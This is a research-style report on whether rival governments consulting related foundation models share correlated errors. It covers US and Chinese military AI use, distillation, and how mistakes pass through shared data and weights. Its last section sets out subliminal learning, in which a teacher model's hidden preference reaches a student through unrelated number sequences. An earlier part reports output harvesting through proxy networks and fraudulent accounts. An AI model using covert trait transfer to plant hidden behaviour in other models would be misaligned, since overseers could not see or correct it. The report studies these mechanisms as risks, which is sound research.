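# Correlated errors when rival states consult similar foundation models

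## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Governments and armed forces now use large AI models to summarise reports, estimate what foreign states intend and suggest responses. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and those models have similar designs and training text. Rival governments may therefore be taking advice from models prone to the same mistakes.

Suppose two states have sent warships into a disputed strait. Each has watched the other recall sailors from leave, load ammunition and move a hospital ship forward, and each government asks an AI model whether the other is preparing to strike. Neither is. Both navies are taking ordinary precautions because they fear an attack. But both models tend to treat these signs as preparation for an attack, so both return "probably yes". Each government raises its alert level, the other side's satellites detect the change,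 and both governments then question their models again with more alarming evidence. If only one of the models had this tendency, one government would have stayed calmer, though that might not have been enough to prevent the escalation.

The case is invented, but this kind of mistake is plausible. An opposing fleet's intentions are usually ambiguous, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) found language models less reliable on politically ambiguous questions with many actors than on economic and logistical ones. The paper tested the models on the 2026 Middle East conflict while it was still unfolding.

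### Foundation models and AI advisers

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following words across an enormous body of text. This requires no human labelling and gives the model a general command of language and knowledge of many facts. In the second stage, adaptation, someone fits the model to a particular job, either by training it further on a smaller set of examples or by describing the job in a written prompt. The same base model can therefore be used to draft contracts for a law firm and threat assessments for a defence ministry.

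This is economical, but it leads to what Bommasani and colleagues called "homogenization", in which many applications depend on a few base models and every adapted model inherits the defects of its base. They observed in 2021 that almost all the leading language systems already descended from a handful of models.

In this report, a model family is all the models that come from one developer or from one set of base weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), including versions that other people adapt from them. For example, an army's contractor might download a model and train it further on the army's own manuals. The resulting model belongs to the same family as the original, even though it has a new name and uses military vocabulary. If a rival state's contractor starts from the same download, the two armies will be using models from the same family, possibly without either knowing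 it.

An AI adviser is a model that officials or officers use to summarise, estimate, forecast or propose options, while humans take the decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how strategists might use one to condense documents, predict an adversary's moves and recommend actions. Some of these uses have begun. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments and flag trends for them to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI in 2024.

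Commanders are interested too. DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, wanted models to help with decision-making and hoped they would "predict things" in intelligence work. The Eighth Army was already using AI regularly to forecast its supply needs. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened ChatGPT and Grok, alongside Google's Gemini, to some 3 million staff. Most of that use is presumably office work, and the number of people with access doesn't show how often a model's estimate reaches a minister.

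Ellis said that the CIA's tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but that protects only partly against a model's errors. Horowitz (2026) describes automation bias, in which overconfident users come to see a technology as a sure solution and become less likely to look for its errors and catch them. A missed error matters little when a calculator is splitting a restaurant bill, but it could do great harm when an algorithm is identifying missile launches. A person who bases a decision on an estimate without noticing that it is wrong passes the error on.

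### Errors that coincide

People have long guarded against an adviser's mistakes by seeking a second opinion. Whether this works depends on which questions the second adviser gets wrong. In the table below, an official asks adviser P ten yes-or-no questions, then checks the answers with either adviser Q or adviser R. Each of the three advisers gets seven answers right and three wrong.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
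|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser P | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Adviser Q | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Adviser R | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

P and Q disagree on six questions and are both right on the other four. Every error by either adviser is therefore on a question where their disagreement gives the official a reason to look harder. P and R agree on all ten questions, including the three where both are wrong, so nothing prompts the official to look again. Comparing P with R may even do harm, because the official can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

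Averaging works the same way. Suppose each adviser gives the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent when the adviser is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. On question 1, the average of P and Q gives the correct answer 55 per cent, just above even. The average of P and R gives it 20 per cent, no better than P alone. The same arithmetic is behind the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses tends to beat any single guess. Spiro (2026) explains in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that this works only when people err in different directions, so that their errors cancel.

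Error correlation is the degree to which two advisers are wrong on the same questions, and in the same direction, beyond what chance would give. If two unrelated advisers each err on 30 questions out of 100, they will both err on about nine by chance (30 per cent of 30). The correlation is zero at nine shared errors, one half at 19 or 20, and one at 30. Direction matters when the answers are quantities. If one adviser overestimates an enemy's submarine fleet by ten and the other underestimates it by ten, both are wrong but their average is correct.

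Real models resemble P and R more than one might hope. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three commercial models from three different companies, so buying from several companies does not guarantee an independent second opinion. The CIA wants several suppliers, but Defense One reports that Ellis's stated reason was to stop any single company from constraining the agency's use of AI. Having several suppliers protects the agency's access to AI but may do little to improve accuracy.

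Two rival governments differ from the official in one important respect: neither sees what the other's adviser produced. Nobody is in a position to compare the answers or average them. Correlation still matters, because it changes the combinations of beliefs that the two sides bring to a crisis. Take again two advisers that each err on 30 questions in 100:

| Out of 100 questions | Both governments misled | Only one misled | Neither misled |
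|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 9 | 42 | 49 |
| Fully shared errors | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Each government is wrong equally often in both rows, but correlation replaces cases where only one government is wrong with cases where both are wrong or both are right. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not measurements, but they show why the effect on a crisis is hard to guess, because it depends on whether two misled governments are more dangerous than one.

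### Where the worry comes from

People worried about shared weaknesses long before AI, and the usual term for the problem, monoculture, comes from farming. By 1970 seed companies were producing most American hybrid corn from plants with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which saved them the expense of removing tassels by hand. Then a new race of a fungus appeared that was exceptionally destructive to plants with that trait. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent of the US crop, or some $8 billion in current terms. Buying seed from a different company gave farmers little protection because so many companies relied on the same trait.

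Spiro cites 2011 work by Haldane and May on a similar problem in finance. When banks use the same risk models, their holdings look diversified until they all fail at once.

For algorithms, the worry first arose in hiring. In 2016 Cathy O'Neil described Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same screening algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formalized the idea and showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for each firm individually. Later writers broadened the term. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies "monoculture" to any case where many decision-makers rely on the same *or similar* data or models, and names foundation models as one of the causes. This wider definition is more useful for studying rival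 states, which may well consult models that are related but not identical.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped formalise the worry about monoculture, warn in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* against being convinced by a quick analogy with agriculture. They reject the common complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use, although they may be different people. They give more weight to the objection that monoculture loses information, since a diverse set of algorithms can supply a wisdom of crowds that a single algorithm cannot. A possible remedy is to combine the algorithms into one that everybody uses, but they doubt that this is practical. It looks even less practical between rival states, because both governments would have to agree to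 pool their AI advisers.

Writers on AI risk took up the theme as AI models became widely used as agents and advisers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost of building leading models keeps their number small, so many AI systems will be built on a few similar models and share failure modes, security holes and biases. They add that overlapping training data and the practice of training models on other models' output could make this worse. They also discuss AI advisers in military decisions, but they do so in the part of the survey on conflict and cover correlated failure under network effects.

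Writing on AI in government comes closer. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) considers whether AI would reduce groupthink in a crisis by challenging leaders' assumptions, or make it worse. It examines a single group of decision-makers, not the relation between that group and its opponent. The closest match to the naval case is a scenario at the end of *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Several governments rely on models with similar designs and overlapping diplomatic training material. All the models mistake minor drills for preparations for war, officials are too used to good advice to question it, and the countermeasures escalate. The essay describes this scenario as "somewhat absurd and imperfect", and it illustrates a possibility without offering evidence of how likely it is.

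Very little of this literature considers two adversaries. The research that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) surveys is largely about hiring, matching markets and fairness to individuals. Employers who share an algorithm compete for the same candidates, but they do not arm themselves against one another in response to its output. Results from that setting may apply to a military crisis, but each one needs a separate argument for why it does.

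### Two questions

The problem has two parts. The first is the empirical question of how correlated the errors are among the models that rival governments consult. Researchers have measured parts of this, though on public models and mostly with civilian questions. It is much harder to find out which models armed forces run on classified networks and how much their own adaptations change those models' errors.

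The other question is whether correlation makes a crisis safer or more dangerous. The naval case suggests danger. It is an example of mirrored error, in which a shared habit misleads the two sides in opposite directions. Each government wrongly believes that the other is about to attack. Same-direction error, in which both sides make the same mistake about the same thing, might instead keep the peace. If both advisers overrate the army of state A, A's government expects to win and its rival's government expects to lose, so the two can settle without fighting, on terms that reflect a balance of power that does not exist. Measurement gives little help here, and the case for either outcome has to rest on formal models and analogies with earlier crises.

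## Which models American, Chinese and other armed forces use

Two governments can make the same model-driven mistakes only if they use related models for related work. If one government uses its model to fill in travel forms and the other uses its model to interpret fleet movements, the models' shared origin hardly matters in a crisis. Assessing the risk therefore requires knowing which models each side uses and what it uses them for.

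The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announces which companies it has signed agreements with and how many of its staff log in to use AI models, but says little about what they ask. Outsiders learn about the models used by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) mostly from tenders, patents and research papers. Tenders show what units wanted to buy and papers show what researchers tried, but neither shows that officers rely on these models.

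### American models, from office work to secret networks

The largest American deployment is GenAI.mil, the secure platform through which Pentagon staff use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon unveiled it with Gemini in December 2025 and added the other two on 31 August 2026.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The department counted more than 1.3 million users by the start of May 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The figure was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and in September more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department's May announcement mentioned "tens of millions" of prompts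 over five months, or roughly 15 to 75 per user, which is a few a week at most.

Most of the work also seems to be routine. The platform's models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and Vincent describes the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. Reports to Congress are a typical example (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Planning and policy work could include asking the models for advice, but an estimate of a rival navy's intentions would normally draw on secret intelligence, which staff are not allowed to enter into an unclassified system.

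The models on classified networks are therefore more relevant to a crisis. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of Grok) and the start-up Reflection, and it added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approvals cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. The department said the models would "elevate situational understanding" and support decisions in complex operations, which is close to what an AI adviser would do.

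But some of the eight approved companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the department did not say when their models would become available. In a July letter, Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the terms. She asked what testing it does to compare the accuracy of models from different providers, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

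The Pentagon's eight suppliers don't amount to eight independent advisers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, called Microsoft and Amazon Web Services "infrastructure companies", so they may mainly provide computing capacity for other companies' models. The model families known to be in wide use are Gemini, GPT and Grok, plus any open-source models the department adopts. After a bad experience with a single partner, Michael wanted "diversity of supply" to avoid depending on one company, which was also the CIA's reason.

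The partner was Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks before the May agreements as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused such a term. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

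Anthropic went to court twice because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The exclusion stands for now. Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

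A model may remain in use after an order to remove it. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Still, the episode shows that a military can decide to drop one of its main models within weeks, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so any list of deployed models may soon be out of date.

### Chinese tenders, patents and products

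Since early 2025, the AI developer named most often in Chinese military procurement has been DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry by late May 2025, including repeated references to the same documents. The earliest record was from February, shortly after DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) used a stricter count and found dozens of distinct documents over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. These are a small share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day.

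McFaul and Bresnick have analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they describe a unit that in August 2025 wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, question answering, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda systems. They conclude that the PLA is experimenting across a wide range of tasks, but caution that public tenders do not allow comprehensive claims about what it has adopted.

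More recent tenders show that the PLA's interest extends to DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected:

| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for development work on an "intelligent command information system" |
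| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on an internal network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations |

Only the command system sounds like one in which a model might advise a commander, and that notice was for servers to develop it on. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Counting notices can also exaggerate the number of systems. The requirements in the cyber range notice of July 2026 include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The two notices may be for different stages of one project.

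Some Chinese documents directly describe AI giving crisis advice. In October 2024 a research academy belonging to NORINCO, a large state-owned arms company, applied for a patent on a military language model that builds on ChatGLM, an open model family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Haver translates several prompt templates from the application. In one, the model takes the role of policymaker, military commander or security adviser, receives intelligence reports and early warnings, and must produce action plans, policy recommendations and emergency measures. The application fully describes an AI adviser, but a patent requires only a design, so the filing does not show that the system was built.

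TRS, a Chinese data company with defence customers, announced in March 2025 that it had integrated DeepSeek's R1 into its own model. It appears to have used R1 to build a strategic simulation tool, whose suggested uses include predicting how international crises escalate and how states will react to an intervention. TRS also says that "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities are customers for a related model that handles intelligence from public sources. Haver warns that suppliers have reason to exaggerate what their tools can do. If TRS's claims are true, parts of the PLA already have a DeepSeek-based product for intelligence work, and a similar tool for crisis forecasting is on sale.

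Opinions within the PLA differ. In February 2024, researchers at its Academy of Military Science argued that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve command systems, but that the tools' weaknesses in intelligence could have catastrophic consequences there. Cheung and Lau, who call adoption "nascent", describe pilot projects and support from influential defence institutes, but also technical complaints, including that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produces high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Chinese police forces have also adopted DeepSeek, but still use it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, much like the American office work on GenAI.mil.

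### American weights in Chinese hands

The Pentagon's known suppliers are American, and the PLA's recent tenders name Chinese models, so the evidence here does not show both militaries using the same model. Any overlap between the two sides' models has to come from what they were built from.

The simplest route is to download an American model and adapt it. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a study describing a research prototype for military open-source intelligence, which they had adapted from Meta's Llama 13B. According to Haver, they claimed it could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They also wrote that current language models were unsuitable for direct use in such work because they invent facts too often.

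In October 2024, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology filed a patent application that repeatedly refers to small Llama models for processing satellite imagery. DataExa, a company that claims several branches of the PLA as customers, said in 2023 that it had developed its military model on a platform that integrated Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project. But a video of the product showed its intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM.

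Most of these references to Llama date from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, so this source of overlap is probably shrinking. But a model with a Chinese name can still be built on an American one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen advanced Nvidia chips for modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" most likely refers to a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on outputs from R1.

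Llama could link the two militaries only if the United States also used it, and the Pentagon has not said which open models it will run on classified networks. But its new interest in open-source suppliers creates the most direct route to a shared base model, because the PLA can download any weights that an American company publishes.

### Distillation and the argument about it

Closed models such as GPT and Claude cannot be downloaded, but anyone who can query one can train another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, may pass on some of the original model's mistakes along with its skills. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found military-linked researchers using distillation widely. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington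 research institute, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters identified about two dozen further cases.

MyJoyOnline, which carried the full story, reports two cases in which Chinese researchers used American language models. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare, wanted a model to process sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. According to their 2025 paper, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries, producing a system that could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial training examples for a model that classifies text for social media monitoring and content moderation.

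The student models in both cases were derived from American models, but for narrow tasks. A student model trained to summarise code has had little exposure to its teacher's tendencies in assessing foreign governments. The teacher models were also several generations behind those the Pentagon was approving in 2026. Some of the review's other examples have no bearing on language models' advice. Researchers at the defence technology university, for instance, shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone.

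A third case, closer to strategic judgement, is a patent application that the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute filed in June 2024. It covers a method for turning online reports of political and economic events into datasets for analysing strategic operations. According to Haver, the application discusses fine-tuning the language model involved through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface. A model used this way would influence which events analysts see and how they classify them. Cheung says that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing Western models' reasoning steps, in part for tactical decision-making. If they succeed, models trained on those steps will reproduce the Western models' ways of reaching conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves.

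What China's commercial developers have done could matter much more, because the PLA is now trying to buy their models. If DeepSeek or Moonshot trained its main models on the outputs of American ones, every military system built on those models derives partly from American models. US officials accuse several of these companies of such training. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation, citing concern about "unauthorized model distillation" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their final report, published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China said that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from leading American models.

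China rejects the accusations, calls them AI "hegemonism" and says that American firms have engaged in similar practices. In July 2026 Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation, and credited its own innovations. Neither the chairmen nor Moonshot are neutral, since the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems and Moonshot has a commercial interest in the denial. McFaul and Bresnick, who work at a Georgetown University research centre, write only that DeepSeek and others "reportedly" distilled American models.

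Much of this dispute is about permission, which doesn't matter for error correlation because a student model can inherit a mistake whether or not its developer had the right to query the teacher. If China's counter-accusation is true, American and Chinese models have been learning from each other, which would make them more similar. The House report also mentions that American firms sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. This link requires no fraud, and some of those firms may well supply American laboratories too.

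### Chinese weights in American companies

Open weights also travel from China to the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three American companies told investigators for the November report. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It thought replacing one of them could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost at once.

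The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the base. None of the three cases is military, but this one is probably the most important for armed forces because the adapted model's new name hid its family from users.

According to IANS, the committees found some of the same model families in Chinese military tenders and at major American companies. This is good evidence that a Chinese armed service and American businesses use the same base models. There is no comparable evidence that American officers or intelligence analysts use them, and customer support is very different from crisis advice. The chairmen want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and to adopt an "AI bill of materials", a record that would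 let buyers trace the models inside a product. The record would mainly serve security, but it would also help in studying shared errors, because nobody outside the supply chain can currently trace a model's lineage reliably.

### Allies and third states

Countries that don't train leading models of their own can buy access to an American or Chinese service, or download weights and run them domestically. France is better placed than most because it has a strong domestic developer, Mistral.

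China is trying to get other countries to use its AI. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have described cheap technology exports as a way to create lasting dependence. According to Haver, TRS, the company with the DeepSeek-based crisis simulator, says it has been expanding its open-source intelligence business in the Middle East, South-East Asia and Latin America. That doesn't show that it has sold the simulator to any foreign government.

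This suggests that shared models may become a bigger problem for rivals other than the United States and China. Those two countries can each insist on domestic suppliers, but two hostile neighbours with small AI industries might both choose the best free model, and their adaptations might change it very little. Confirming this inference from the market would require evidence about particular pairs of states.

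The table compares the main documented cases. The last row is civilian.

| State | Model | Lineage | Kind of use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Three American developers | Unclassified office work, including planning and logistics | Strong: official announcements and user counts |
| United States | Models under the May 2026 agreements | American; the open models are unnamed | Situational understanding and decision support on classified networks | Strong for the agreements, weak for actual use |
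| United States | Claude, through Maven | Anthropic | Classified work; under a removal order since March 2026 | Strong for past use, uncertain for the present |
| China | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax | Chinese; US officials allege distillation from American models, which China and Moonshot deny | Office and medical work, cyber training, development of command systems | Strong for the wish to buy, weak for use in operations |
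| China | TRS strategic simulation tool | DeepSeek R1 | Forecasting crises and reactions to them | Weak: the supplier's own claims |
| China | Open-source intelligence model | Meta's Llama 13B | Research prototype for intelligence analysis | Good that researchers built it; none that units use it |
| China | Unit 96941's code model | Domestic model trained on GPT-3.5 summaries | Processing military source code | Good for the lineage: the unit's own paper |
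| China | North University of China's text classifier | Training examples from Claude 3 Haiku | Social media monitoring | Good for the lineage; not a crisis adviser |
| United States (companies) | Qwen, Composer 2 and others | Chinese open weights | Customer support and programming | Strong: company statements to Congress |

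## How separately built models come to make the same mistakes

The known American and Chinese military systems mostly run on different models, so a shared model cannot explain much of any overlap in their mistakes, but other shared components might. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail on the same cases.

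Researchers tested whether sharing training data leads models to make the same mistakes. They trained small models on census and credit records to predict facts about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each model learned from different people in the same dataset. The models were about equally accurate in both versions, but those trained on the same records generally failed on the same individuals more often.

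Models may instead make the same mistakes because some cases are hard, as *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) points out. Every speech recogniser may fail on a noisy recording, whatever components it uses. A foreign government's intentions may be similarly hard to read, and analysts in two capitals could misjudge them without using AI.

Suppose a researcher estimates from a parade photograph that a new missile can fly 2,000 kilometres, and says this is a guess. Hundreds of news stories, blogs and reference pages repeat the number without the warning. The true range is 1,300 kilometres, too short to reach a certain island base. An American company and a Chinese company each train a model from scratch, with no contact between them. A second Chinese company trains its model on the American model's answers. Officers then ask all three models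 whether the missile can reach the base.

### The same public text

The two models trained from scratch would both be trained on web pages that repeat the claim. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that many developers use public internet data because it is convenient to collect. If hundreds of pages follow the missile's name with "2,000 kilometres", predicting that number reduces a model's error in pretraining, even if every page copied the same guess. Pretraining does not check whether the pages have a common source. The two companies' models can therefore learn the same false answer even if the companies share no code.

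Gaps in the public record have a similar effect. If the missile's owner never published its test results, both models have to learn about its performance from what outsiders wrote. They also learn about past crises mainly from the accounts that people chose to publish.

Spiro offers some evidence that models absorb human mistakes from text. He compared how far three American models and human forecasters misjudged the chances of events in each subject area. The models' pattern of errors strongly resembled the human pattern from before ChatGPT's release. The evidence is weak because the comparison covered only five subject areas and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

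Repetition may also matter less than expected. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". The models' favourite answer was also the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, they overwhelmingly chose "carrot" over "potato", although "potato" is the more common word. Repetition may matter more for the missile question, which has one correct answer, than for these prompts, which have many. Still, the number of pages that repeat a claim does not reliably predict whether a model will repeat it. The models' training text also overlaps only partly, because private data outweigh public data in many companies' closed models, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

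### The same weights

Suppose the American company publishes its model's weights and a contractor fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further, on an army's manuals. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what the adapted model takes from its base, including factual knowledge, associations and the opinions it tends to express. Fine-tuning commonly changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights, and mostly teaches the model a format for its answers. Manuals that never mention the missile would probably not change the model's figure of 2,000 kilometres for its range. The contractor could add examples with the correct range, but teaching a model new facts this way makes it more likely to invent others.

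Habits of judgement also seem to survive fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two open models, OLMo and T5, and swapped the sets of example instructions that had turned each into an assistant. They trained each of the four combinations of base model and instructions three times to allow for chance, then measured 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which a model might prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instructions, and tests on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the result. Two armies that adapt the same base model would probably keep many of its biases, even if their training examples had nothing in common.

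Choosing a larger model from the same family may not prevent shared mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) found that failure modes persist across model sizes within a family, and suggested shared design and training as a plausible but unproven cause.

A common base does not always make failures more alike, however. In a second set of experiments, which used photographs of celebrities, *Picking on the Same Person* found that classifiers built on a shared image model failed on the same people less often than classifiers trained only on those photographs. The researchers suspect that the classifiers without the shared base had picked up quirks of that one collection. With both images and text, training only a final layer on top of an unchanged base produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Heavy adaptation may therefore make two armies' models less likely to fail in the same cases,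 though these were small models from 2022.

### Answers copied from another model

The second Chinese company might distil the American model by sending it a million questions, a few of them about missiles, and training its own model on the replies. If one reply is "2,000 kilometres", the company's model learns that figure even if it never appeared in the web text it was trained on. Unless someone checks the replies, the wrong ones go into the training data too.

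*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that a teacher's overconfidence also passes to its student, which then makes up facts where it should express doubt. But *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites work showing that even an accurate student may often disagree with its teacher, and notes that distillation adds its own distortions.

Copying can also happen unintentionally. Parikh notes that models now train on a web increasingly written by other models. Once someone posts the American model's answer on a public page, the first Chinese company's next model can learn it.

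It would be more worrying if errors could pass through training data unrelated to missiles. In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud reported an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. Then they ask the student to name its favourite animal. In a version of the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student named cats in 91.1 per cent of its answers, up from 3.1 per cent before training.

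Cloud's team found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the team's explanation: if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, learning to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Tang and colleagues then showed that a shared base helps transfer but is not necessary for it. They varied the starting weights, training text, size and architecture of small open models, and found some transfer in every case. In the Pythia family, when teacher and student had the same base, 97 per cent of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. In the OLMo family, the figures were 86 per cent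 and about 10 points. When the teacher came from one family and the student from the other, they were only 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

Experiments on larger models also suggest that the effect is weak across model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student trained on numbers from a Qwen model did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo.

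The advantage of a shared base may shrink when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from its text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models in that setting. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can obtain those probabilities, but a developer who queries a closed commercial model usually sees little more than the text.

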